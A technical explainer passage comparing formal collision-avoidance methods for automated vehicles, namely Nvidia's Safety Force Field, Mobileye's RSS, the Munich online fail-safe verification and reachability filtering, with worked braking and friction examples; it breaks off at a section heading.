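On a real road, a position has two dimensions, so a claimed set becomes a solid shape in space and time that gets longer as the car goes faster. The safety procedure must also bring the car's sideways movement to zero. The car can go straight ahead while it brakes, hold its current steering angle, or line up with the road. The first two need no lane information, which is useful in car parks. Nistér and colleagues add that cars usually perceive lanes with less redundancy than obstacles. On a fast bend, though, a straight claimed set would run into the next lane, so the safety procedure has to follow the curve.

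Other road users have different safety procedures. For an inattentive pedestrian, the procedure can be running in any direction at full speed. The ego vehicle then assumes only that human running speed is limited, so it drives cautiously. Nvidia also has a check for cautious driving near pedestrians, called Last Safe Arrival, which does not assume that they see the car before it is in their path.

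The Safety Force Field handles hidden road users much as RSS does. The software adds imaginary cars at blind corners and imaginary people between parked vehicles, with reasonable limits on their speed. Nister and colleagues suggest twice the speed limit as a possible cap for hidden cars.

### The safety potential

An overlap between claimed sets shows a danger but not which actions would reduce it. The Safety Force Field therefore uses a safety potential, a number that is zero when two claimed sets are well apart and positive when they overlap. One version assumes that both cars brake and can pass through each other. It takes the time each car would keep moving after first contact, counted as zero for a stationary car, and combines the two times into one number. The table applies this version to the oncoming cars, using the square root of the sum of the squared times.

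| Gap when both start braking | First contact | Speeds at contact | Time still moving | Safety potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5 m | after 3 s, at rest | 0 and 0 m/s | 0 and 0 s | 0 s |
| 30 m | after 2 s | 5 and 0 m/s | 1 and 0 s | 1 s |
| 20 m | after 1 s | 10 and 5 m/s | 2 and 1 s | 2.2 s |

Both cars brake at 5 m/s², so each car's speed at contact is five times the time it still needs to stop. A higher potential therefore means a harder impact.

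The safety potential rises abruptly once the claimed sets touch. If the gap is only 10 centimetres too short, the potential is already 0.2 seconds. The proof requires a function with a well-defined slope everywhere, so the designers smooth the potential and let it start rising slightly before the sets touch, which also provides a small margin. The "force field" is the slope of the potential, which shows how a change in a car's position, direction or speed would make the situation better or worse.

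Write $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the states of the two cars (position, direction and speed) and *ρ* for the safety potential. The chain rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial x_A}\cdot\frac{dx_A}{dt} + \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial x_B}\cdot\frac{dx_B}{dt}.$$

The first term depends on what car A is doing and the second on what car B is doing, so car A can calculate its own contribution without predicting B's next move. In the 20-metre case, the faster car contributes +1.34 per second if it keeps its speed, 0 if it brakes at 5 m/s² and −0.80 if it brakes at 8 m/s². Its safety procedure contributes 0, so it must brake at 5 m/s² or harder.

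How the two times are combined affects which guarantees hold. Nistér and colleagues also suggest adding them. In the same example, the faster car's safety procedure would contribute +0.33 and the slower car's −0.33. The total is still zero, which is enough to rule out collisions between cars that comply. But the designers also promise that a compliant car never contributes to increasing danger, and the faster car would break that promise just by carrying out its safety procedure. The patent application allows for a stricter condition, under which each car's safety procedure must contribute zero or less, but the plain sum does not meet it in this example.

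### Why compliant cars do not collide

The proof depends on the fact that a car's claimed set does not grow while the car carries out its safety procedure. Take a car with speed *v* whose braking must lie between $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$. The front edge of its claimed set is where it would be if it braked at $b_{\min}$. Now let it brake at some permitted rate *b* for a time *τ*, and then recalculate. At a time *s* after that, the new front edge lies behind the old one by

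$$(b - b_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2 + \tau s\right),$$

as long as the car is still moving. This is never negative, because *b* is at least $b_{\min}$. The same calculation with $b_{\max}$ shows that the back edge never moves backwards. The new claimed set therefore fits inside the old one.

The designers have to choose the braking schedules so that this property holds. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so if each recalculation assumed that the brakes were starting from nothing, the front edge would keep moving forward.

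Suppose two cars begin with a safety potential of zero and both comply. If the potential later became positive, there would be a last moment at which it was still zero. After that moment, each car would do at least as well as its safety procedure, so the potential would increase no faster than if both cars carried out their procedures. Neither claimed set would grow if they did, so the potential could not increase. It therefore never becomes positive, the claimed sets never overlap, and the cars never touch.

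With more than two road users, the same argument applies to each pair. A car's safety procedure satisfies the requirement towards all its neighbours at once, so the car always has an acceptable action.

The guarantee of no collisions requires that everyone start with claimed sets that do not overlap, that everyone comply, and that nobody brake harder than the maximum schedule. Ng adds in *DRIVE Labs*, a series of articles by Nvidia's engineers, that perception and vehicle control must stay within their design margins. If another driver does not comply, the proof establishes only a limit on the ego vehicle's own contribution.

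The patent application also uses the potential to assign fault after a collision. A road user is at fault if they behaved worse than their safety procedure during the unbroken period of positive potential before the impact, or if they were in an unreasonable state, such as driving far too fast.

*Safety Potential (SP)*, an entry in an online catalogue of measures of how critical a traffic situation is, states that no empirical analysis of the measure's validity is available, so it is unclear how well the measure tracks danger in real traffic.

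### Finding an acceptable control

A car's two main controls, steering and acceleration, form a grid of options. For each neighbour whose claimed set overlaps the car's, the software finds the earliest point of contact in space and time. It then calculates how a small change in steering or acceleration would move that point, compares each combination of the two with the safety procedure, and marks it as acceptable or not.

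In the simple vehicle model in the patent application, each neighbour's constraint divides the grid along a straight line. If the safety procedure is a single manoeuvre, every line passes through that manoeuvre's point on the grid. Two neighbours usually leave a wedge of acceptable controls with the safety procedure at its tip, and more neighbours may leave only the safety procedure itself. For example, if another car pushes in from the right, the ego vehicle can brake or swerve left. If a second car is close on the left, the ego vehicle has to brake hard and follow the road.

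The Safety Force Field makes the kind of correction described earlier. It replaces the planned action with the closest combination of braking and steering that is at least as safe as the safety procedure. Ng calls it an independent supervisor that can veto the planner or a human driver. Once the overlap is gone, the planner takes over again. Nister and colleagues note that designers may prefer an action somewhat inside the acceptable region to one on its boundary.

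Nvidia supplied the method to developers as a module of DriveWorks, its software kit for automated driving. In release 3.5, the module read lists of obstacles and the car's own motion, with road structure as an optional input. According to NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field* page for that release, the module corrected any control that violated a constraint. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface* lists the available safety procedures. In the default procedure, each road user held its steering angle and stopped, but developers could choose a straight line or the direction of the road instead. They could also make claimed sets widen further into the future to allow for uncertainty and reaction time. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* describes a picture of the grid that shows safe controls in green, unsafe ones in red, the original control as a black circle and the corrected control as a blue circle.

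Some settings made the proof less applicable to the module. Developers could have the module keep only nearby obstacles with high-confidence speed estimates, or ignore stationary obstacles. Such filters probably prevent many needless interventions, but the obstacles they remove place no constraint on the car. The module also counted the frames in which it predicted a collision and those in which it changed the controls. NVIDIA describes the running averages of these counts as a way to see false positives, so its engineers evidently expected some.

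Suk, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator* that with a crude planner the module would do nothing until a crash was imminent and then brake suddenly. Nvidia had not released its source code, so they built their own version for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained a neural network to predict claimed sets and used the safety potential to drive the car all the time. Over 50 runs in orderly traffic, their car reached an average of 1.40 destinations, against 0.30 for CARLA's version of RSS, and went longer without an accident. When other cars sometimes ignored signals and their surroundings, their car still reached more destinations, but the RSS car went longer without an accident. In the most aggressive traffic, the RSS car went 2,594 time steps without an accident and their car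 went 1,886. These results are weak evidence about Nvidia's module, because the proof does not cover claimed sets predicted by a neural network.

### Traffic rules in a separate layer

The Safety Force Field contains no traffic rules. Nistér and colleagues give the example of a sign that forbids U-turns on Thursdays between 4 and 6 pm. If collision avoidance depended on reading such signs, or on recognising the colour of a traffic light, a misreading could disable it in an emergency. Engineers would also have to validate the sign and light recognition together with the collision avoidance. The collision-avoidance layer therefore applies its constraints to all road users, regardless of who has priority, and a layer above it handles right of way.

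That upper layer needs a definition of yielding. Yielding to another road user means not constraining them, and leaving enough margin that they can see they are not constrained. For instance, a car turning across oncoming traffic may go first only if the approaching drivers will clearly not have to brake for it. Working out who should yield is a separate problem that involves lights, signs, local customs and who arrived first.

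The definition becomes vague once the car has joined the traffic. Suppose it turns left into a road and then has to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Drivers who were some distance away now have to brake for it. At some point the car's duty to yield ends and the ordinary duty of following drivers begins. Nistér and colleagues call yielding "a polite best effort" and do not say exactly when this change happens.

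A car can therefore obey every constraint and still drive badly. It can stop in the middle of a junction and block the crossing traffic, because standing still is always acceptable. It could also run a red light if the junction were clear.

A car can also take priority by being the first that can no longer stop before the junction. Suppose a car on a side road is travelling at 10 m/s and is 9 metres from the main road. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop, so its claimed set already extends into the junction. A car on the main road, travelling at 15 m/s and 30 metres away, needs 22.5 metres to stop. Because it can still stop, it will have to, even though it has priority. The car on the side road has therefore failed to yield without violating the Safety Force Field.

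RSS's rules, by contrast, rank the routes through a junction, so the car on the side road would break them as soon as it could no longer stop and the paths conflicted. But the RSS checker needs information about who has priority.

Nvidia's own design does not completely separate collision avoidance from the reading of traffic lights. In the patent application, Nister and colleagues consider a car that might be hidden behind a building at a junction. If the light is yellow for the ego vehicle, the software should assume that the hidden car could be about to enter. If the light is green, the software may ignore the hidden car or give it a shorter claimed set, because cross traffic would be stopping at a red light. A wrong reading of the light could therefore remove a constraint from the collision-avoidance layer, a dependency the designers set out to avoid.

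### Merging slowly into a full lane

Nistér and colleagues claim that the Safety Force Field has an advantage over any method that measures lengthwise and sideways distances separately and requires at least one of them to be safe. They say such a method cannot allow a car to push diagonally into a congested lane at low speed. RSS is such a method, though they do not name it.

Suppose traffic is crawling at 1 m/s and the ego vehicle is moving left in front of another car. The ego vehicle's front is entering the left lane ahead of that car, while its rear is still alongside. The two cars overlap lengthwise, so the lengthwise distance is unsafe. The ego vehicle's front is in the other car's path, so the sideways distance is unsafe too. Under RSS this is a dangerous situation. Because the sideways distance became unsafe last, the ego vehicle must stop moving sideways.

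With the response time, acceleration and braking values used earlier, RSS would allow the merge only once the ego vehicle's tail was about 1.6 metres ahead of the other car's front bumper. The Safety Force Field compares the cars' actual shapes, so only the part of the ego vehicle that is in the left lane has to be ahead by the stopping distance. At 1 m/s, that distance is about 12 centimetres for a car braking at 4 m/s², or 1.7 metres with the same worst-case allowance for response time. The difference between the two rules is most of a car's length, and in a traffic jam that much extra space may never open up.

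Nvidia's claim is therefore correct for the lane-based rules of RSS, but not for every version. Where there are no lanes, RSS uses the cars' probable arcs instead of lane directions, and a developer might treat a jammed merge the same way. Ng says that the joint calculation needs more computing power than separate checks, and Nvidia runs it on graphics processors.

The advantage also depends on the right-of-way layer above the collision-avoidance layer. A slow merge usually works because the driver behind sees the nose of the merging car in the way and brakes. The ego vehicle has then constrained that driver, which it should avoid under Nvidia's definition of yielding. The collision-avoidance layer permits the manoeuvre, but a strict right-of-way layer would still keep the car waiting.

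### Mobileye's charge of copying

A week after Nvidia's announcement, Mobileye accused Nvidia of copying RSS. In *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, called the Safety Force Field a "close replica" and an inferior version of RSS. He matched Nvidia's terms to those of RSS: "safety procedure" for proper response, "unsafe situation" for dangerous situation, "critical moment" for danger threshold and "reaction time" for response time. He also wrote that Nvidia had approached Mobileye in 2018 about working together on safety and then backed out.

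Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv. Baumer (2019), in *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*, quotes him as saying Shashua "is wrong in this matter". Huang said both companies used mathematics to keep cars from causing accidents, but that their methods differed. The article gives no technical detail to support this.

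Mobileye published first, in 2017. Nvidia's guide also dates the company's mathematical paper to 2017, and the earliest filing on which the patent application relies is from February 2018, but Nvidia did not release the design until March 2019. These dates are consistent with either copying or independent work.

Suk and colleagues rightly call the two concepts "quite similar", though they cite a comparison table by Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. For cars in a single lane, the two methods give the same following distance apart from the response time. This match is weak evidence of copying, because anyone who assumes that the leader brakes hard and the follower brakes gently will get the same stopping distances.

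Shashua also criticized Nvidia for leaving out what he considered the most important part, the safety procedure. He found only one simple example in its paper, which he thought would produce a useless driving policy. The guide does describe several ways to steer while braking, but it gives no braking values, so nobody could calculate a following distance from it. RSS also leaves its values to regulators, but it specifies the form of each response much more fully.

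Mathematically, RSS and the Safety Force Field differ most in what a car must do once there is danger. RSS prescribes a response that depends on which distance was last safe. The Safety Force Field allows any control that does at least as well as the safety procedure, and uses the slope of the potential to find these controls.

The RSS formula compares only the positions where the braking cars stop, so it can give an unsafe gap when the follower brakes harder than the leader. The Safety Force Field's claimed sets would reveal this danger because they include the cars' positions at every moment.

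RSS and the Safety Force Field also use different limits for the lead car's braking. RSS uses the hardest reasonable braking, whereas Nistér and colleagues expect the limit to be the hardest braking the car is physically capable of. The physical limit protects a driver who brakes unusually hard in an emergency, but it lengthens everyone's following distance. At 25 m/s, raising the limit from 8 to 9 m/s² adds about 4 metres.

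Shashua also wrote that the Safety Force Field replicates all five RSS rules, but this is doubtful for the fifth, which requires a car to evade a crash if it can do so without causing another. Nvidia's design allows a car to swerve when that is at least as good as braking for every neighbour involved, but never requires it to. Nistér and colleagues warn against relying on evasive manoeuvres, because such manoeuvres may not work and could endanger other road users in ways that are hard to predict.

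## Fail-safe trajectories verified while the car drives

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and Nvidia's Safety Force Field both specify in advance what a car should do in danger, which is usually to brake. A group at the Technical University of Munich has the car compute a new emergency manoeuvre in every planning cycle and check it against everything that nearby road users could legally do. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, present this "online" (during the drive) method as a safety layer for existing planners. They promise "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already tested a forerunner on an automated car at Carnegie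 Mellon University.

### One planning cycle

Pek and Althoff describe the steps in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. The planner produces an intended trajectory that is comfortable and accounts for what other road users will most likely do. The software then predicts every position that those road users could legally occupy over the next few seconds. These regions grow quickly, so the intended trajectory often enters one eventually.

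The software therefore looks for the last moment on the intended trajectory from which the car could still escape. It keeps the trajectory up to that moment and attaches a fail-safe trajectory, a short manoeuvre that avoids all the predicted regions and ends in a safe state, such as standing in a suitable place. If it can verify both parts, the car follows the combined trajectory in the next cycle. Otherwise the car continues on the combined trajectory from the previous cycle and carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre if it reaches that part. Usually a new plan passes the check before then, and the car stays on its intended trajectory.

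The proof is another induction. The car starts at a standstill, where its fail-safe trajectory is to stay put. Suppose that in some later cycle it is on a verified path. In the next cycle, the software either verifies a new path or fails to, in which case the car still has the old one. The old path remains valid because the earlier prediction already covered everything other road users could legally have done in the meantime. The car is therefore on a verified path in either case.

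A fail-safe trajectory in the Munich experiments lasts about five seconds, so it must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Pek and Althoff accept an end state if the car is far enough behind the vehicle ahead either to stop, even if that vehicle brakes fully, or to swerve into the next lane. They calculate the stopping distance with the RSS formula, but leave out the extra acceleration during the response time. They add a second formula for a car that brakes harder than the one ahead, because the RSS formula can give an unsafe gap in that case. In the earlier example of two cars at 25 m/s, with the rear one braking at 8 m/s² and the front one at 4 m/s², the second formula requires a gap of 1 metre, while the RSS formula requires none.

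In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, outside expert Harold Thimbleby objected that a stationary car is not always safe, for instance on a British motorway. The method relies on drivers behind keeping the distance the law requires.

### Where another car could be

A road user's reachable set at a given time contains every position, speed and heading the road user could have at that time. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) computes this set from all the starting states that fit the sensor measurements and all the controls within stated limits. Unlike a claimed set in the Safety Force Field, a reachable set also covers speeding up and changing lanes.

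Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car, which is 40 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 10 m/s. Assume the car can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s² and will not exceed 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), values that Pek and Althoff list for other vehicles. The table shows how far the car's front bumper could have moved.

| Time | Shortest distance (full braking) | Longest, within the speed limit | Longest, with no speed limit |
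|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7.5 m | 12.4 m | 12.5 m |
| 2 s | 10 m, stopped | 26.3 m | 30 m |
| 3 s | 10 m | 40.2 m | 52.5 m |
| 4 s | 10 m | 54.1 m | 80 m |

After one second, the oncoming car's bumper is somewhere within a 5-metre stretch of road. After three seconds, the stretch is 30 metres long and just reaches the crossing point. A planner that assumes constant speed would allow four seconds for the turn, but only three are certain. If the turn takes 3.5 seconds, the ego vehicle has to wait. If the oncoming car were 60 metres away, the ego vehicle would have 4.4 seconds and could go.

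Assuming that other cars obey traffic law shrinks their reachable sets. In the example, the speed limit gives the ego vehicle an extra half second, because a car free to speed could reach the crossing after 2.5 seconds. Priority can matter far more. If the oncoming car faced a red light, its legal positions would end at the stop line. Koschi and Althoff's map divides the road into short lane segments, each with a driving direction and connections to other segments, so the software can limit each car's predicted positions to places it may legally go. If the developers leave out a rule, the predicted region only gets larger, which makes the ego vehicle more cautious but no less safe.

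Cutting the forbidden areas out of the physical reachable set can still leave places that a car could have reached only by driving through a forbidden area. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) addresses this problem for a road with a no-passing sign. It computes a smaller region that still contains all legal behaviour, which gives the ego vehicle more room.

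Other drivers sometimes break the law. According to CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the Munich group's prediction tool drops an assumption for an individual road user as soon as it detects that the user has violated it. If a driver exceeds the speed limit, for example, that car's region grows as in the last column of the table. Developers can also widen the lanes in the map to allow for drivers who stray slightly over the markings.

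None of this protects the car against a sudden first violation. The software verified the current fail-safe trajectory only against lawful behaviour, so a driver who runs a red light can invalidate it before the software updates its prediction. Ron Chrisley, another of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre, argued that a system based on how people actually behave might prevent some of these collisions. The verification also depends on assumed physical limits. Pek and Althoff assume that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s and accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², but a running child can exceed both.

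To account for hidden road users, Koschi and Althoff add phantom vehicles and pedestrians, much as the Safety Force Field does. *Don't double it* (2026) warns that worst-case assumptions about hidden traffic can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and make the automated car unpredictable to others.

### Swerves, stopping places and computing time

The fail-safe planner first tests whether braking alone would avoid every predicted region, since passengers tend to prefer that. If braking is not enough, it looks for a swerve. Take a car at 13.9 m/s approaching a stationary obstacle, with the limits from Pek and Althoff's experiments: 4 m/s² for braking, 8 m/s² sideways and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds for both. By their formulas, it has to start braking 28 metres before the obstacle but can wait until 17 metres to swerve into the next lane. (The second figure leaves out the time needed to straighten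 up again.)

Much of that advantage comes from the gentle braking limit. If the car could brake at 8 m/s², 16 metres would be enough to stop. At higher speeds, swerving takes less distance than even hard braking, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. At 25 m/s, the car would need about 47 metres to stop and 31 to swerve.

The Munich method partly answers the Nvidia designers' objection to evasive manoeuvres, because it checks a swerve in advance against all legal movements of the surrounding traffic. It also gives control over where the car ends up. For example, a fail-safe trajectory can take the car to the far side of a junction, whereas a fixed braking response might leave it standing in the middle.

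This takes more computation than the RSS distance formulas because the software has to predict the regions and then solve two optimisation problems, one for the motion along the road and one for the motion across it. Pek and Althoff measured 13 to 26 milliseconds per check in three test-drive scenarios, on a processor they had slowed to 1.2 GHz. In recorded dense traffic, prediction took 20.1 milliseconds on average and fail-safe planning another 16.1. The computing load varies with the number of road users, so the method in Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* starts with a coarse, cautious check and refines it if time allows.

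*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that gentler emergency braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the software has to predict further ahead and is more likely to reject a plan needlessly. From 13.9 m/s, a car stops in 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s² and in 7 seconds at 2 m/s². In the extra 3.5 seconds, the front of the region in the junction example would advance another 49 metres. The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

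### Test drives and interventions

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested the method on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. According to Benjamin Heydecker, in the Science Media Centre's collection, the tests covered three planners in two traffic scenes. Even with a planner that was unaware of other road users, the car executed only safe trajectories. Pek and colleagues conclude that the method could drastically reduce accidents. Heydecker accepts this only in comparison with the same automated cars without the safety layer.

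Noel Sharkey objected that the study took place entirely in simulation. Pek and Althoff's 127 experiments in a BMW 7 Series partly address this objection. In one, they put a foam car in the test car's lane and used a deliberately bad planner that picked random speeds and weaved from side to side. The planner accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the obstacle, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the car just in front of it. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the shoulder. In their last example, they used a foam pedestrian with simulated movements and timed its step into the road so that braking would not be enough. The car moved into the left lane and then stopped. It avoided a collision in all 127 runs, but the moving road users in these examples existed only in its software.

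To find out how often the method would intervene in ordinary driving, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17-kilometre route near Munich in afternoon traffic. They ran the checks afterwards, treating the driver's inputs as the intended trajectory. On the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

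| Reason for the failed check | Checks | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | Needless |
| Solver failed to find a fail-safe trajectory | 14 | Needless |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | Needless |

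Most of the needless failures came from gaps in the map or the rules, which developers can fill. One intervention can include several failed checks. All seven in the last row came from a single car entering a parking area. The longest needless intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. At the average speed of these trips, that means braking at about 2 m/s². Pek and Althoff think passengers would not notice this immediately, but the driver behind probably would notice it.

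Outside experts got a less favourable impression from the 2020 study. John McDermid pointed to an example where the car would be on a fail-safe path more than half the time. Heydecker described stop-and-go driving at low speed, and a car that steered around a pedestrian on the pavement in case they stepped off it. The contrast with 1.64% is understandable because a human driver anticipates trouble and mostly keeps a reasonable distance, which leaves the check little to correct, whereas the study used critical scenes and at least one planner that ignored the traffic. How often the safety layer intervenes therefore depends heavily on the planner above it.

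### Filtering controls against a hostile driver

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) allows for another driver who is trying to crash into the ego vehicle, and does not rely on traffic law. Its method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, works backwards from a collision to find every combination of relative position, heading and speed from which the other car could force a crash no matter how the ego vehicle responded.

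Working backwards makes the method less cautious than predicting forwards. A forward prediction blocks off every place the other car might be in three seconds, even though the ego vehicle will see which way that car goes and can react. The backward calculation includes those reactions, so its unsafe region is smaller.

The calculation assigns each relative state *x* a value *V*, which is positive if the ego vehicle can still escape and zero or negative if it cannot. Write $u_R$ for the ego vehicle's controls, $u_H$ for the other driver's, and *f* for the resulting rate of change of *x*. When *V* gets close to zero, the controller accepts only controls that satisfy

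$$\min_{u_H} \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x, u_R, u_H) \ge 0.$$

*V* must not fall even if the other driver makes the worst possible move. The Safety Force Field makes each car responsible only for its own contribution to the danger, whereas Leung and colleagues require the ego vehicle to compensate for the other driver's as well. The controller picks the permitted controls that best follow the planned trajectory. It does this 100 times a second, while the planner above it updates about three times a second.

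This speed is possible because the computer calculates *V* in advance and stores it in a table. Seven numbers describe the two cars, and a second neighbour would add four more, but the calculation already takes a great deal of computation beyond five. Leung and colleagues also assume that both cars have the same limits on power, steering and tyre grip. Against a faster attacker, the ego vehicle might have no state from which it could stay safe forever, so the guarantee would hold only for a limited time.

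They tested the controller on a full-size car in a lane swap, in which two cars start side by side and must change places within a short distance, as at a motorway entrance. The ego vehicle avoided a collision even when the other car drove dangerously, whether carelessly or on purpose. The filter was safer than following the planner's trajectory unfiltered. It was about as safe as switching to the strongest avoidance manoeuvre near the boundary, and smoother. Each encounter involved two cars, and some included a wall at the roadside. In dense traffic, the same assumption would leave a boxed-in car with few or no acceptable controls.

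### Checking learned planners

The planner whose trajectories the Munich check verifies can be a neural network. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports that the car executed only safe trajectories also when its planner used machine learning. Pek and Althoff rule out machine learning for computing the fail-safe trajectories, because the component that does this must always finish on time and be auditable.

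*SanDRA* (2025) applies reachable sets to driving decisions made by a large language model. It uses the most likely trajectories of other vehicles to rule out options in which the ego vehicle would break a traffic rule, and their full reachable sets to rule out collisions. If the likely trajectories turn out wrong, the ego vehicle could therefore commit a traffic offence, but it should not cause a crash. The system computes fail-safe solutions in parallel, and its guarantee again holds only if other road users keep to the assumed rules.

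*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each component that proposes a manoeuvre to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan. A separate verifier then compares the fail-safe trajectory with the worst-case positions of other road users. This separation would suit a learned planner, because the only consequence of a poor proposal is that the verifier rejects it. But an end-to-end driving model might not provide a list of other road users, which the verifier needs to compute their reachable sets.

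## How the guarantees depend on brakes, road surface and perception

The proofs so far assume that the car's brakes, response time and measurements meet certain conditions. A 2019 study by Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast examined how well Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) works when real cars and roads have to meet those conditions. Koopman and Osyk worked for Edge Case Research, and Weast for Intel, which supported the research. The study came out of a joint project to validate RSS externally and improve it. Intel and Mobileye's test fleet was already using the model.

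### A crash the distance formula misses

Koopman and colleagues found through computer modelling that the RSS formula can give an unsafe gap when the rear car brakes harder than the one ahead. Their analysis also covers a rear car that starts out faster.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The response time is 0.5 seconds, and the ego vehicle does not accelerate during it. The RSS formula gives

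$$15 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 8} - \frac{20^2}{2 \times 4} = 15 + 56.25 - 50 = 21.25 \text{ m}.$$

The table follows both cars from the moment the lead car brakes, for that gap and for a slightly longer one.

| Time | Ego speed | Lead speed | Gap, starting from 21.25 m | Gap, starting from 23.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 21.25 m | 23.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 30 m/s | 18 m/s | 15.75 m | 18 m |
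| 1.5 s | 22 m/s | 14 m/s | 5.75 m | 8 m |
| 2.4 s | 14.5 m/s | 10.2 m/s | 0 m (contact) | 2.25 m |
| 3.5 s | 6 m/s | 6 m/s | −2.25 m | 0 m |
| 5 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m | 2.25 m |

In the calculation, the ego vehicle's position overlaps the lead car's before the two separate and end exactly bumper to bumper. A real ego vehicle would hit the lead car at a relative speed of about 4 m/s while both were moving.

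Koopman and colleagues therefore add a second distance, which covers the moment when the two speeds are equal. Before that moment the gap is still closing, and afterwards it is opening again. If Δ*v* is the difference in speed at the end of the response time, the required gap is

$$d = (v_r - v_f)\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b_{\max})\rho^2 + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2(b_{\min} - b_{\max})}.$$

In the example, Δ*v* is 12 m/s and the terms are 5, 0.5 and 18 metres, for a total of 23.5 metres. The car must keep the longer of this distance and the original one.

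The correction is needed only when the rear car has the better brakes and is still the faster one at the end of the response time. One example is an automated car with good brakes behind a loaded lorry. The correction also makes sense only if the two cars reach equal speed before either has stopped. This requirement appears in the derivation but not in the two conditions listed with the final formula. A developer who programmed only those two conditions would get a gap of 71 metres for a lead car at 10 m/s, which is safe but longer than the 58.75 metres needed.

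### Where the braking figure comes from

RSS takes the ego vehicle's minimum braking, $b_{\min}$, as given. In reality the tyres and the road determine it. Tyres can push against the road with at most *μ* times the force that presses them onto it, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. On a downhill slope, the car presses on the road a little less and gravity pulls it forward, so the hardest possible braking at slope angle *θ* is

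$$b = g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta),$$

with *g* at 9.81 m/s². The table applies this to a car travelling at 25 m/s, using illustrative values of *μ*.

| Surface | Braking, flat road | Stopping distance | Braking, 10% downhill | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (*μ* = 0.8) | 7.8 m/s² | 40 m | 6.8 m/s² | 46 m |
| Wet (0.5) | 4.9 m/s² | 64 m | 3.9 m/s² | 80 m |
| Snow (0.2) | 2.0 m/s² | 159 m | 1.0 m/s² | 320 m |
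| Ice (0.1) | 1.0 m/s² | 319 m | 0 m/s² | does not stop |

The slope reduces the car's braking deceleration by about 1 m/s² on every surface. On a dry road this hardly matters, but on snow it doubles the stopping distance, and on ice it cancels all the braking the tires can provide.

Bends also reduce the braking available, because the tyres must supply the sideways force that turns the car. A car rounding a bend of 100 metres' radius at 20 m/s needs 4 m/s² for turning. If the wet road allows 4.9 m/s² in total, and the two demands combine at right angles, about 2.8 m/s² remains for braking. Banking can increase or reduce the grip, depending on which way the road tilts. Koopman and colleagues remark that calculating the stopping distance on "a downhill corkscrew turn" would suit a final exam in college physics, even with all the values known.

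The car does not have complete information about the factors that affect its braking. Its brakes lose force when they overheat or are splashed by a puddle. Brake pads and tyre treads wear down, tyre pressure changes, and anti-lock braking and stability control may interact with an emergency stop in ways the developers did not expect.

The danger with the car ahead is instead that it brakes harder than assumed. Its owner may have fitted stronger brakes or stickier tyres, and the strength of the driver's leg also matters. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 *g*, but nobody can guarantee that no car on public roads does. Some materials have a coefficient of friction above 1, so a rigorous proof would require restricting which tyres people may buy. Manufacturers could cap braking force, but then cars would take longer to stop in emergencies where nobody is behind them.

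Conditions can also change after the car has started to brake. A car that brakes from 25 m/s at 8 m/s² for one second covers 21 metres and slows to 17 m/s. If it then reaches ice, where it can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs another 145 metres to stop. On dry road throughout, it would have stopped in a total of 39 metres. An average friction value for the road does not help much, because braking depends on the surface under each tyre. The lead car may brake on a cleared track through the snow while the ego vehicle, half a metre to one side, has its wheels on ice.

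Koopman and colleagues also describe a valley with ice at the bottom. The lead car slides down, up the far side and then back towards the ego vehicle, which is sliding down to meet it. (They cite video of cars sliding on winter roads, and a lorry that spilled slime eels across a highway, as evidence that odd things happen to road surfaces.)

### The price of one wrong number

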